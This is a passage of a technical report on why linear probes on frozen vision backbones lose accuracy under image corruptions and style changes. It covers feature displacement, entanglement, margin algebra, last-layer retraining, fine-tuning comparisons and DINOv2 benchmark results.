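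For a similar reason, the radius is a weak basis for comparing backbones. Suppose cats and dogs are 0.2 apart in one backbone and 0.8 apart in another. A displacement of 0.1 would move a cat halfway to the dogs in the first but only an eighth of the way in the second. Liu and colleagues do not divide the radius by the distance between classes, so their comparisons show which backbone's features move further but not which is more likely to produce errors.

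### How one style change moves many features

DivergenceRadius also leaves out the direction of the movement. Ngweta and colleagues describe direction with a linear mixing model:

φ(x) = Az

Here z lists the factors behind the image, both content and style, and A is a fixed matrix with one row per feature and one column per factor. The idea comes from a theorem by Zimmermann and colleagues, in which contrastive training recovers the factors up to a rotation. Ngweta and colleagues also let A stretch and skew the factors, requiring only that A be left-invertible, so different values of z always produce different features.

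Suppose an image has two content factors, c₁ and c₂, and one style factor, s, and A mixes them as follows:

φ₁ = c₁ + s

φ₂ = c₂ − s

φ₃ = c₁ + c₂ + s

Raising s by 1 raises φ₁ and φ₃ by 1 and lowers φ₂ by 1. All three features move although only one factor changed. The displacement is (1, −1, 1) for every image, whatever its content, because these numbers are the style factor's column in A. If a is that column and the style changes by δ, then

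φ(x′) − φ(x) = δa

Under this model, an alteration can therefore change many features while exposing only a few directions. Four style factors can expose at most four independent directions and their combinations, even in a ResNet-18's 512-dimensional feature vector.

The content in this example is still intact, since φ₃ − φ₁ = c₂ and 2φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ = c₁. But the style direction, (1, −1, 1), is close to the c₁ direction, (1, 0, 1), with a cosine similarity of 0.82. A change of style therefore looks much like a rise in c₁ to anyone who has seen only clean images. If A were a pure rotation, its columns would be at right angles and this overlap could not occur.

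Real networks can follow this linear model only roughly. A contrast factor of 0.3 removes 70% of an edge filter's response, so the first layer changes more for an image full of strong edges than for a smooth one. In the linear model, the same contrast change would move both images' features equally. Ngweta and colleagues show that their method works on simulated data built to fit the model, but this cannot show that photographs fit it. A more direct test would be to compare the displacement vectors of many photographs under one alteration, which should all be parallel if the model holds.

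### Entanglement in the CIFAR-10 features

Entanglement is the mixing of content and style factors in the same features. To measure it, Ngweta and colleagues used the correlations between features and alterations mentioned in the section on pretraining, with s = −1 for an original image and s = +1 for an altered one. They treated the feature with the highest correlation as the style feature and the remaining k features as content. Their entanglement score is

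√[ (1/k) Σᵢ corr(φᵢ, s)² ]

The score is 0 if the alteration does not change the average of any content feature, and it rises as more of these features shift. They also used least squares to fit a weighted sum of all the features that predicts s. The next table gives the entanglement score and the correlations for the best single feature and the weighted sum.

| Features | Alteration | Best single feature | Weighted sum | Entanglement |
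|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | contrast | 0.490 | 0.927 | 0.243 |
| | rotation | 0.746 | 0.936 | 0.212 |
| | saturation | 0.641 | 0.882 | 0.204 |
| | blur | 0.319 | 0.716 | 0.090 |
| SimCLR | rotation | 0.368 | 0.945 | 0.182 |
| | blur | 0.304 | 0.719 | 0.096 |
| | contrast | 0.094 | 0.897 | 0.076 |
| | saturation | 0.120 | 0.738 | 0.071 |

With equal numbers of original and altered images, a correlation of r between a feature and whether an image is altered means that the feature's average shifts by 2r/√(1 − r²) standard deviations. Rotation shifts the most affected supervised feature by about 2.2 standard deviations, while low contrast shifts the most affected SimCLR feature by only 0.2. The black corners of the rotated images may cause part of the shift under rotation.

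For the supervised features, the entanglement scores rank the alterations in the same order as the probe's accuracy drops: contrast, rotation, saturation, blur. Ranking by the best single feature instead puts rotation and saturation ahead of contrast. Low contrast seems to shift many features moderately rather than any one very strongly, which fits its effect on every edge filter in the first layer.

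The SimCLR features partly repeat the pattern. Rotation has by far the highest entanglement score and by far the largest accuracy drop. The other three alterations have low scores and small drops, though contrast and saturation swap places between the two rankings. Ngweta and colleagues do not make this comparison, and four alterations per backbone are too few to test the pattern, because two unrelated rankings of four items would match exactly one time in 24 by chance.

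Which directions are exposed also depends on how the backbone was pretrained. Ngweta and colleagues measured a third backbone, IP-IRM, which was pretrained on the similar CIFAR-100 images and adds a training step meant to separate the factors. Its entanglement was highest for contrast (0.188), followed by rotation (0.114), saturation (0.044) and blur (0.022).

SimCLR's features seem to retain information about contrast. No single feature has a correlation with contrast above 0.094, but the weighted sum reaches 0.897, almost as high as for the supervised features. The mixing model predicts this pattern when a style factor contributes a little to many features. The SimCLR probe still loses only 1.2 points on low-contrast images, so a change that is easy to detect in the features can do little harm. The harm also depends on how far the features move and how the probe weights them.

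### Artistic style that nearest neighbours barely show

Large transformers keep artistic style in a similarly hidden form. *Probing vision transformers across abstraction and style*, a set of poster notes from the University of Toronto, tested frozen ViT-B/16 backbones on pictures of everyday objects restyled after 1,000 artworks. Each object appeared in many styles, and each style was applied to many objects. In the late layers, a picture's nearest neighbour by cosine similarity had the same artistic style less than 1% of the time for all five kinds of pretraining tested (supervised, CLIP, BEiT3, DINOv3 and MAE).

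They then kept the backbone frozen and trained a linear map from its 768 features to 256 numbers, with a loss that rewards placing pictures of the same style close together. After this mapping, a picture's nearest neighbour had the same style about 88% of the time. A linear map cannot add information about the picture, so the features must already have contained the style.

The two results are compatible. Suppose changing the object moves the features by 10 units and changing the style moves them by 1 unit at right angles. A picture's nearest neighbour will always be the same object in another style, 1 unit away, because a different object in the same style is 10 units away. If a linear map discards the object directions, only style remains, and the neighbours then match by style. Nearest-neighbour search uses the total distance between pictures, so it can miss a style direction that a linear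 classifier could easily use.

The map did not remove the content completely. When a stronger style map returned a picture in the wrong style, that picture more often showed the same class of object. This also suggests that the features mix style and content, although some of the mixing could come from the style transfer itself, which does not apply a style to every object in exactly the same way.

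The Toronto notes also include a test in which researchers used an image generator to turn photographs of scenes into line drawings, then checked whether each drawing's nearest neighbour belonged to the same scene category. It did for 97.9% of drawings with DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, but for only 25.5% with MAE. Both backbones were ViT-B/16s, so the gap comes from pretraining, not architecture. The change of style may not explain the whole gap, because MAE features also tend to separate categories poorly in ordinary photographs.

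### Robust and fragile channels

Some channels inside a network change less than others under corruption. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, use the term "pathway" for the whole computation that leads from the image to one channel in a given layer. Let z be the channel's output for image x, and ẑ its output for the corrupted image h(x). Their distortion measure is

D = ‖z − ẑ‖ / ‖x − h(x)‖

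The feature z is γ-robust if D is below a chosen threshold γ, and the pathway is γ-robust if its average D over many images is below γ. If a corruption changes the image by 10 units and the channel's output by 2, then D is 2/10 = 0.2, so the feature is robust for γ = 0.3 but not for γ = 0.1. Dividing by the change in the image keeps a pathway from looking fragile just because the corruption was strong.

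To test whether robust pathways matter for accuracy, Yang and colleagues ranked the channels in the first stage of a pretrained ResNet-18 by their average D and set either the robust half or the fragile half to zero. They then trained a linear classifier on clean images and measured the gap between clean and corrupted accuracy. The gap was smaller when they kept the robust half, both for the full network and for classifiers attached to earlier layers. This held for all 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C.

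This experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation because it changes which channels the network can use. But a smaller gap can also come from lower clean accuracy. A channel that always outputs zero has a D of 0, so it counts as perfectly robust even though it carries no information.

Another experiment in the same paper shows that this can happen. Yang and colleagues developed a training method that selects robust first-stage filters early in training and fills the remaining places with shuffled and flipped copies of them. They also applied it at several depths of ResNet-18. The table gives each depth as the number of stages up to the changed one, using the paper's numbering.

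| Depth of the change | Clean ImageNet | ImageNet-C | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| no change | 69.2% | 32.9% | 36.3 |
| 1 | 68.6% | 34.8% | 33.8 |
| 3 | 69.1% | 33.2% | 35.9 |
| 5 | 68.6% | 33.0% | 35.6 |
| 7 | 67.7% | 32.1% | 35.6 |
| 9 | 66.5% | 30.6% | 35.9 |

With the change at depth 9, the gap is 0.4 points smaller than in the ordinary network, but accuracy is lower on both clean and corrupted images. At depth 1, accuracy on corrupted images rises by 1.9 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that it is best to select robust pathways before fragile ones can affect later layers. But the evidence for a steady decline with depth is limited. When they repeated the depth 1 version with eight random seeds, ImageNet-C accuracy ranged from 34.2% to 37.6%, a wider spread than the difference between depths 1 and 5.

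### Early and late layers

Yang and colleagues also found that the share of γ-robust features in an ordinary pretrained ResNet-18 fell with depth. Under Gaussian noise, fog and most other ImageNet-C corruptions, it was high after the first stage and much lower in the deepest layers they measured. Scale could explain part of this decline. D divides by the change in the image but not by the usual variation in the layer's output, so a deep layer with larger values would look less robust even if its relative change were the same.

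Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, used a relative measure. They defined the sensitivity of a layer as

| 1 − d(train, test) / d(train, train) |

where d is the average squared distance between the layer's features for two sets of images. Both sets come from the same group, such as blond men in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. If training images lie 20 units from one another on average and test images lie 25 units from the training images, the sensitivity is 0.25. It is 0 when the test images are as close to the training images as those are to one another.

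For groups that were rare in the training data, sensitivity was highest in the penultimate layer, which produces φ(x), and much lower in earlier layers. The layers differed less for common groups. Uselis and Oh argue that the lower sensitivity of earlier layers helps explain why probes on them often do better under a shift. A later section covers this result with the other repairs.

Uselis and Oh's main measurements do not involve altered images. The main difference between a blond man in the training set and one in the test set is that the network has already trained on the first picture; the two need not differ in style. A high score in the penultimate layer may therefore mean that the network memorised its few training examples of blond men, a possibility that Uselis and Oh also raise. They report similar results for noise added to the input, which is closer to a corruption shift.

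The sensitivity score also depends on how tightly a layer groups its training images. Supervised training tends to pull all images of a class towards a single point in the last layers, an effect called neural collapse. If the average squared distance between training images shrinks from 20 to 5, the same extra 5 units between training and test images give a sensitivity of 1 instead of 0.25. The penultimate layer can therefore look more sensitive even when the test images have moved no further in absolute terms.

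Reports on CLIP suggest the opposite. *PISA* (He, Yang and Wang, 2026), a paper on object detection, reports that CLIP's deeper features resist noise better than its shallow ones but lose much of the visual detail. The evidence is a visual comparison of feature maps, which show a layer's responses at each position, for clean and noisy copies of the same image. Deep feature maps are coarse and have few strong responses, so two of them can look alike even if their feature vectors differ enough to change a probe's prediction.

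Their visual comparison of feature maps also disagrees with Liu and colleagues' measurement of CLIP's final features. They judge ResNet-50 to be more robust to noise than ViT-B/16, whereas ViT-B/16 had the smaller DivergenceRadius under Gaussian noise. Both findings could be true if the ResNet is steadier in its intermediate layers and the ViT in its final output, but feature maps alone cannot establish that.

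Real differences between networks may also explain part of the disagreement about depth. *PISA* reports that a Swin Transformer, the image backbone of the detectors it adapts, tends to enlarge small differences between similar images from layer to layer. Yang and colleagues found fewer robust features in the deeper layers of a ResNet-18. CLIP may behave differently because it learned from far more varied images, which would be consistent with Van Assel and colleagues' theory.

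The evidence that late layers are more exposed is therefore stronger for the ordinary supervised networks in these studies than for CLIP, where the contrary claim rests on visual inspection. None of the three studies measured how far an alteration moves the features at each layer relative to the distance between classes. Researchers could compute this ratio for any frozen backbone from pairs of original and altered images, and it would show whether an altered image is still closer to its own class than to another.

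## How a clean-trained linear probe turns moved features into errors

A linear probe can mislabel an altered image even when the image's features stay close to those of its own class, because the label also depends on the probe's weights. Since the probe is linear, a few lines of algebra give the exact condition for an error.

### When a displacement causes an error

Take an image x whose correct class is y, and let k be any other class. The lead of y over k is

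m(x) = (w_y − w_k)·φ(x) + b_y − b_k

where w_y and w_k are the rows of W for the two classes. The margin is the smallest such lead over all the other classes. Write d for w_y − w_k and δ for the displacement φ(x′) − φ(x). When x′ replaces x, the constants b cancel and the lead becomes

m(x′) = m(x) + d·δ

The probe makes a mistake if d·δ is less than −m(x) for at least one class k. That class need not be the one with the second-highest score on the clean image.

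The dot product d·δ equals ‖d‖‖δ‖cos θ, where θ is the angle between d and δ. A displacement at right angles to d therefore has no effect on the lead, however long it is, and no displacement can change the lead by more than ‖d‖‖δ‖. This is one reason DivergenceRadius, which ignores direction, does not predict accuracy exactly.

Displacements in most directions do little harm. In a space with 512 dimensions, like ResNet-18's features, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.04 with d, so only about 4% of the displacement's length lies along d. When an alteration lowers accuracy a lot, its displacements probably overlap with the probe's weights much more than random ones would.

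### A worked example

Suppose a probe has to tell cats from dogs using three features that measure cat-like shape, cat-like texture and drawing style. A photograph of a cat has φ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the constants b are zero. The probe's weights give d = (1.0, 1.5, −0.5), perhaps because a few of the dogs in the training set were drawings. The cat's lead is

1.0 × 0.6 + 1.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0 = 1.8

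Repainting the photograph moves the features by (−0.1, −0.8, 1.2). The lead changes by −0.1 − 1.2 − 0.6 = −1.9, which brings it to −0.1, so the probe labels the cat a dog. The style feature moved furthest, but the texture feature caused most of the drop because its weight is three times as large in magnitude.

Suppose sharpening the photograph moves the features by (0, 0.5, 1.5). This displacement is longer than the one from repainting (1.58 against 1.45), but the lead does not change, because the gain of 0.75 from texture cancels the loss of 0.75 from style.

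A different probe on the same features could have d = (1.8, 0.3, 0), which has nearly the same length but relies mostly on shape. The table compares the two probes.

| Probe | Clean | Repainted | Sharpened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture-heavy, d = (1.0, 1.5, −0.5) | 1.80 | −0.10 | 1.80 |
| Shape-heavy, d = (1.8, 0.3, 0) | 1.32 | 0.90 | 1.47 |

The shape-heavy probe classifies all three images correctly, but training on this clean photograph would favour the texture-heavy probe because its loss is lower. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the correct class's lead. On the clean photograph, the texture-heavy probe's lead of 1.80 gives a loss of 0.15, and the shape-heavy probe's lead of 1.32 gives a loss of 0.24. The shape-heavy probe has the lower loss only on the repainted image, at 0.34 compared with 0.74.

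The shape information that Hermann and colleagues' clean-trained classifiers left mostly unused is a real case of this kind.

### What the length alone can guarantee

If nothing is known about the direction of a displacement, its length can still rule out an error. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, proved that a linear classifier keeps its prediction as long as

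‖δ‖ ≤ m(x) / ‖w_y − w_k‖

for every other class k. The right-hand side is the distance in feature space from φ(x) to the boundary between the two classes.

They proved this for worst-case perturbations, meaning every change to the pixels below a fixed size, including changes chosen to cause errors. The algebra holds for any displacement of the features, so it also applies to a blurred image if we know how far its features moved. But their sensitivity measurements don't apply to blur or restyling, which usually change the pixels by more than they allowed.

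The guarantee is conservative. Nern and colleagues trained probes on backbones that had undergone adversarial training, which makes features steadier. With a backbone pretrained on CIFAR-100, the probe classified 42.2% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under attack, but only 13.4% of the images met the guarantee's condition. Every image that met it kept its prediction.

A probe with a stronger guarantee against feature shifts in every direction can still do worse on a particular alteration. In the cat example, the distance to the boundary is 0.96 for the texture-heavy probe and 0.72 for the shape-heavy one. The texture-heavy probe is therefore safer when the direction of the shift is unknown, but only the texture-heavy probe fails on the repainted cat.

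Nern and colleagues also bounded the rise in the loss. For cross-entropy, the average rise under the worst perturbation is at most

2 × (length of the longest row of W) × (average length of the worst displacement)

The last term is called the adversarial sensitivity score. The bound is loose. For the CIFAR-10 probe, it allows a rise of 8.6, but the measured rise was 0.74.

The formula suggests shorter weights should help, and a penalty on long weights did cut the measured rise in loss from 0.74 to 0.46. But the loss can rise less without the probe making fewer mistakes, because halving every number in W and b halves all the margins and changes no predictions.

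The sensitivity scores are more informative about the backbone. One ImageNet backbone scored 1.27 on ImageNet pictures, 2.75 on Intel Image (photographs of scenes), 15.7 on CIFAR-10 and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing). Under attack, the probes were 85.3% accurate on Intel Image, about 16% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on Fashion-MNIST. Nern and colleagues attribute the high scores to the mismatch between ImageNet photographs and enlarged low-resolution images.

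This may be relevant to the supervised CIFAR-10 probe of Ngweta and colleagues, which has the same mismatch. The comparison is indirect because their backbone had no adversarial training and their alterations were not attacks.

### When the classes move closer together

In the cat example, the features moved across a boundary. An alteration can also cause errors by bringing the classes closer together, even if it leaves the features roughly where they were on average.

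Suppose an alteration pulls every feature vector towards the overall average μ and keeps only a fraction a of its distance from it:

φ(x′) = μ + a(φ(x) − μ)

Substituting this into the formula for the lead gives

m(x′) = a·m(x) + (1 − a)·m(μ)

where m(μ) is the lead of y over k at the average point. If m(μ) is zero, all leads shrink in proportion and every prediction survives. But suppose the probe favours class k by 0.5 at the average point. If a = 0.2, an image with a clean lead of 1.8 ends up at 0.36 − 0.40 = −0.04. Errors of this sort should collect in the few classes that the probe predicts for an average feature vector.

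An alteration can move two classes closer together without shrinking the spread within each one. Suppose two equally common classes are normally distributed along d, with centres at −2 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1. A probe with its boundary at 0 misclassifies 2.3% of images. If an alteration moves the centres to −1 and 1 but leaves the spread unchanged, the probe misclassifies 16%, and moving the boundary would not lower that error.

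A displacement that is the same for every image is much easier to undo. It changes the scores by the constant amount Wδ, so subtracting Wδ from b restores every prediction. A fixed change of style produces this kind of displacement in the linear mixing model from the previous section. Low contrast in a real network probably has both effects, since it shifts the average output of many channels and wipes out their weaker responses.

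### Why clean images do not steer the probe away

Exposed directions affect the probe only if its weights use them. During training, each step changes the weights for class k in proportion to

Σᵢ (tᵢ − pᵢ) φ(xᵢ)

Here tᵢ is 1 if image i belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ is the probability that the probe currently assigns to k. Every term is a multiple of a clean feature vector, and none includes the displacement δ. Two sets of weights that do equally well on clean images therefore have the same loss, even if one of them misclassifies every altered image.

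An exposed direction at right angles to all the clean feature vectors is harmless if the probe's weights start at zero, because training never gives them a component along it. The errors come from exposed directions that overlap with useful ones.

The three-feature mixture from the previous section is a good illustration. Its features were φ₁ = c₁ + s, φ₂ = c₂ − s and φ₃ = c₁ + c₂ + s, where c₁ and c₂ are content and s is style. Suppose every clean image has s = 0 and the task is to recover c₁. Two sets of weights both do this perfectly on clean images:

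| Weights on (φ₁, φ₂, φ₃) | Length | Result when s rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (2/3, −1/3, 1/3) | 0.82 | estimate of c₁ rises by 1.33 |
| (2, 1, −1) | 2.45 | estimate of c₁ stays the same |

The weights (2, 1, −1) cancel the style exactly, but they are three times as long as (2/3, −1/3, 1/3). Logistic regression usually includes a penalty on long weights, which favours the shorter ones. Removing the penalty would not help if the weights start at zero, because no sum of clean feature vectors equals (2, 1, −1). The trained probe therefore responds more strongly to a change in style than to an equal change in c₁.

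If the clean images varied in style independently of c₁, the resulting errors would push the weights towards (2, 1, −1). Ordinary photographs do vary in brightness, tilt and colour, so training on clean images pushes the probe's weights somewhat in this direction. It hardly does so for alterations far outside the range of the training images, such as a contrast factor of 0.3.

### When the alteration predicts the label

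A probe can also be trained to rely on an exposed direction. Ngweta and colleagues did this with a misleading alteration, where α sets how strongly the alteration is associated with one half of the classes in training and with the other half at test.

By Bayes' rule, the odds that an altered training image comes from the first half of the classes are α/(1 − α) times what its content alone would suggest. The best classifier for the training data therefore adds the logarithm of that ratio to its scores for those classes when an image is altered. The ratio is inverted in the test set, so the correct adjustment has the opposite sign and the error is twice the logarithm.

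| α | Adjustment learned in training | Error at test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 0.90 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 9.2 |

An error of 4.4 is more than twice the cat's clean lead of 1.8. At α = 1 the ideal adjustment is infinite, and the learned adjustment stays finite only because of the weight penalty or because training ends.

Ngweta and colleagues tested six values of α from 0.5 to 1, with ten repetitions each. The SimCLR probe's low sensitivity to contrast in this test is slightly surprising, because a weighted sum of the SimCLR features detects low contrast almost as well as a weighted sum of the supervised features. A likely explanation is that low contrast moves the SimCLR features only slightly, so a large adjustment would need large weights, which the penalty discourages.

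They ran a similar test on handwritten digits with green as the misleading clue. They trained a small network to predict both colour and digit, which ensured that its features contained the colour. Removing the learned colour feature before training the probe made no difference at α = 0.5 but improved accuracy at every higher value. So the errors came from the probe's use of colour, and the remaining features were enough for the probe to identify the digit.

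These experiments show that a probe will rely on an exposed direction if doing so lowers the training loss. Their conditions are harsher than those of a clean-trained probe, because relying on such a direction does not lower the loss in clean training.

### Retraining only the last layer

If the features still contain the object's class in a usable form, new probe weights should repair the errors without changing the backbone. Research on misleading clues in training data has tried this on whole networks. For example, if most cows in a training set stand on grass and most camels on sand, a network trained on it may do badly on cows on sand. Researchers measure this by worst-group accuracy, the network's lowest accuracy on any combination of animal and background.

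*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) attributes the reliance on spurious correlations to the last layer. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) explain in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* that the method, Deep Feature Reweighting, freezes everything below the last layer and retrains that layer on a small set with equally many images from each group. The reasoning is that ordinary training already teaches the network the animal's features well enough, and only their weighting is wrong. In the table above, balancing the groups sets α to 0.5, so the background no longer gets any weight.

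Le and colleagues tested the method, including on medical data. They agree that it can raise worst-group accuracy but found that the retrained classifier is still susceptible to misleading clues. We would expect this if the clue and the content share features, because the penalty on large weights would still discourage cancelling the clue completely.

The two papers disagree about degree, and neither is mainly about corruption. The training images include both versions of a background, whereas a clean-trained probe has never seen a blurred image. Adding altered images to the probe's training set is a closer test of this report's question.

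### Probes retrained on noisy images

Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, did this with ten levels of Gaussian noise on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. The noise had a standard deviation ranging from 0.08 to 0.80, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The backbones were a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/32, each in an ImageNet version and a CLIP version, and the probes were logistic regressions.

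Each probe trained on every noise level from zero up to some maximum. The total number of training images stayed the same, so a probe trained on two levels saw half as many images at each level as a probe trained on one. The table gives accuracy at several noise levels for two of the four backbones.

| Backbone | Noise in the probe's training | No noise | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
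| ImageNet ResNet-50 | none | 98.4% | 39.8% | 24.8% | 12.4% |
| | 0 and 0.08 | 97.9% | 97.3% | 90.2% | 33.1% |
| | 0 to 0.32 | 96.6% | 96.6% | 96.1% | 87.4% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | none | 98.8% | 89.7% | 71.2% | 31.2% |
| | 0 and 0.08 | 98.5% | 97.8% | 91.5% | 45.0% |
| | 0 to 0.32 | 98.0% | 97.4% | 95.8% | 81.3% |

The clean-trained ResNet-50 probe lost 58.6 points under the mildest noise. Adding that noise to the training set recovered nearly all of them and lowered the score on clean digits by 0.5 points. The backbone did not change, so its features must already have contained the digit in a linearly usable form. A single set of probe weights worked both with and without the noise, but training on clean data alone did not produce it.

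At a noise level of 0.32, even the probe trained at that level was 11 points less accurate than the clean-trained probe was on clean digits. Retraining the weights could not recover these 11 points, either because the features no longer encoded the digit's identity or because they encoded it in a form that a linear classifier cannot use. Some of this loss may be unavoidable, since strong noise hides the digit in the image itself.

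Training on mild noise gave only limited protection against strong noise. The ResNet-50 probe trained on noise levels up to 0.08 was still 90.2% accurate at 0.16 but only 33.1% accurate at 0.32.

Li and colleagues repeated the test on ImageNet photographs of 15 kinds of bird. At a noise level of 0.32, the ImageNet ResNet-50 probe scored 61.7% after clean training and 76.6% after training on levels up to 0.32. The two scores come from different sets of test images. For noise levels included in training, Li and colleagues used held-out pictures from ImageNet's training set, which the backbone had already seen during pretraining. They used ImageNet's validation images for other levels.

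The probe trained on levels up to 0.24 gives a fairer comparison. It scored 75.5% at level 0.32 on the same validation images as the clean-trained probe, so most of the gain is real. In the same comparison, accuracy for the CLIP ResNet-50 rose from 46.5% to 68.6%. But both probes remained far less accurate than they were on lightly corrupted birds. Reweighting the features helps less here than it did for mildly noisy digits, perhaps because telling similar birds apart depends on fine detail that noise destroys.

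Rotation caused smaller losses. A clean-trained probe on the ImageNet ResNet-50 lost 1.2 points on digits rotated by 10° and 3.8 points at 20°. On CIFAR-10, Ngweta and colleagues' supervised probe lost 19.5 points at 15°. Rotation creates black corners, which don't show against MNIST's black background. The smaller loss on digits is therefore consistent with the suspicion that black corners caused part of the CIFAR-10 loss, but digits are also easier to classify and the backbones differ.

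### Full fine-tuning can do worse

Since a frozen backbone passes on its weaknesses, fine-tuning the whole network might seem the safer choice. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared the two on ten pairs of in-distribution and out-of-distribution test sets, starting from MoCo v2 and CLIP backbones. The averages were:

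| Method | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 83% | 66% | 17 |
| Full fine-tuning | 85% | 59% | 26 |

Their explanation is that fine-tuning changes the features unevenly. They prove this for a two-layer linear network that computes vᵀBx, where the matrix B turns the input into features and v is the probe. Training adjusts B only along directions that occur in the training inputs. If an input direction u is at right angles to all of them, gradient updates to B don't change Bu, so those features stay the same as after pretraining. Meanwhile, v adapts to the changed features and no longer fits the ones that stayed the same.

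For example, suppose the correct output is x₁ + x₂ and pretraining has found the ideal single feature, φ = x₁ + x₂. All the training inputs have x₂ = 0.

A probe multiplies φ by a weight v. It learns v = 1 from the training data, and this weight is also correct for inputs with x₂ ≠ 0.

Fine-tuning from v = 0 adjusts v and the feature's coefficient on x₁ together. With very small steps, the square of that coefficient always exceeds v² by 1, and training stops when v times the coefficient equals 1, which happens at v = 0.79 and a coefficient of 1.27. The coefficient on x₂ is still 1, because no training input involved x₂. The fine-tuned network therefore computes x₁ + 0.79x₂, which fits the training data perfectly but is 21% too low along x₂.

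Stopping early would not have helped, because v rises from 0 to 0.79 and never reaches 1. Kumar and colleagues prove more generally that, under their assumptions, fine-tuning never passes through weights that do as well out of distribution as the probe. They observed the same thing in real networks, and found that fine-tuning changed the features of in-distribution images more than those of out-of-distribution images.

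The theorem assumes that the pretrained features are close to ideal for both kinds of data, which could happen if pretraining covered both. It also assumes that the test inputs extend beyond the directions found in the training set. When these conditions failed, fine-tuning could do better out of distribution than linear probing, as it did with the weaker MoCo v1 features and on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set that differs little from CIFAR-10.

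The theory also suggests the remedy of training a probe first and then fine-tuning the whole network from there. In the small case, the probe sets v to 1, so the training loss is already zero when fine-tuning begins and nothing changes. On the ten test pairs, training the probe first beat plain fine-tuning by about 1 point in distribution and 10 points out of distribution, and it changed the features 10 to 100 times less.

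A probe can therefore inherit all of the backbone's weaknesses and still be safer than fine-tuning, which may keep some of those weaknesses and add a mismatch of its own. Kumar and colleagues' ten pairs cover changes of rendering, such as ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, along with new photographs, locations and subtypes of the same classes, but they include no artificial corruptions, such as those in ImageNet-C.

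### When the advantage disappears

Later results suggest that the condition about good features matters a lot. Li and colleagues compared their digit probes with networks trained from scratch on clean digits. All did about equally well without noise, but at the mildest noise level the CLIP ResNet-50 probe fell more than 40 points behind a ResNet-50 trained from scratch. They suggest that such noise is very rare in CLIP's pretraining images. Under rotation, which is more common, the pretrained backbones were only slightly worse at small angles and much better at large ones. Li and colleagues did not test fine-tuning here, so the results show how brittle a probe can be but not whether fine-tuning would have been safer.

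Nern and colleagues did compare the methods, though only under attack. Each cell gives accuracy on clean images and then under attack.

| Backbone's pretraining | New task | Probe | Fine-tuning | Probe, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 70.9% → 42.2% | 94.2% → 3.9% | 93.9% → 1.4% |
| | Fashion-MNIST | 84.0% → 56.2% | 95.1% → 40.0% | 95.0% → 36.0% |
| | Intel Image | 78.5% → 56.8% | 90.1% → 7.5% | 89.2% → 27.1% |
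| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 92.4% → 15.8% | 98.6% → 38.4% | 98.5% → 44.5% |
| | Fashion-MNIST | 87.2% → 0% | 95.7% → 63.5% | 95.6% → 73.9% |
| | Intel Image | 91.2% → 85.3% | 93.9% → 85.8% | 93.9% → 85.9% |

With the CIFAR-100 backbone, the probe kept far more accuracy under attack than fine-tuning did, but was much less accurate on clean images. With the ImageNet backbone, fine-tuning was better on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST and about equal on Intel Image. Training a probe before fine-tuning did not reliably preserve accuracy under attack either, leaving only 1.4% on CIFAR-10 with the CIFAR-100 backbone.

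The sensitivity score, measured on the new images before any training, separates these cases fairly well. It was at most 2.11 where the probe won and at least 15.7 where fine-tuning clearly won. Nern and colleagues regard this as a first indication, which seems right given that it rests on only six combinations of backbone and task. The score can be computed without labels, so a user could check it before deciding whether to leave the backbone frozen.

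## Benchmark results for large pretrained models

Probes on small backbones lost up to 25 points of accuracy on altered CIFAR-10 images and up to 34 points on restyled ImageNet photographs. Newer backbones have a billion weights or more and were trained on far more images. Probes on the best of them lose only a few points to blur, noise and fog, but still lose about 17 points on sketches.

### DINOv2 under mild corruptions

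Liu and colleagues tested linear probes on a frozen DINOv2 ViT-g/14. They applied nine alterations, each at five strengths, to the test images of ImageNet and Food101, a collection of food photographs in 101 classes. On clean images, the probes scored 86.6% on ImageNet and 94.1% on Food101. The table gives the average accuracy over the five strengths, with the drop in percentage points in brackets.

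| Alteration | Weakest to strongest setting | ImageNet | Food101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | factor of 0.7 to 0.3 | 86.4% (0.2) | 91.8% (2.3) |
| Fog | density of 0.5 to 2.5 | 86.1% (0.5) | 90.9% (3.2) |
| Brightness | 0.1 to 0.5 | 85.7% (0.9) | 90.8% (3.3) |
| Gaussian noise | standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.10 | 85.7% (0.9) | 89.7% (4.4) |
| Elastic distortion | scale of 0.01 to 0.05 | 85.0% (1.6) | 89.6% (4.5) |
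| JPEG compression | quality of 70 to 30 | 84.6% (2.0) | 91.2% (2.9) |
| Frost | weight of 0.2 to 0.6 | 83.6% (3.0) | 85.0% (9.1) |
| Glass blur | standard deviation of 0.2 to 1.0 | 82.9% (3.7) | 87.3% (6.8) |
| Defocus blur | disk size of 1 to 5 | 82.2% (4.4) | 87.0% (7.1) |

The study's text gives the Food101 accuracy drop under frost as 3.3 points, but its table lists that figure for brightness. The drop under frost, calculated from the accuracies, is 9.1 points.

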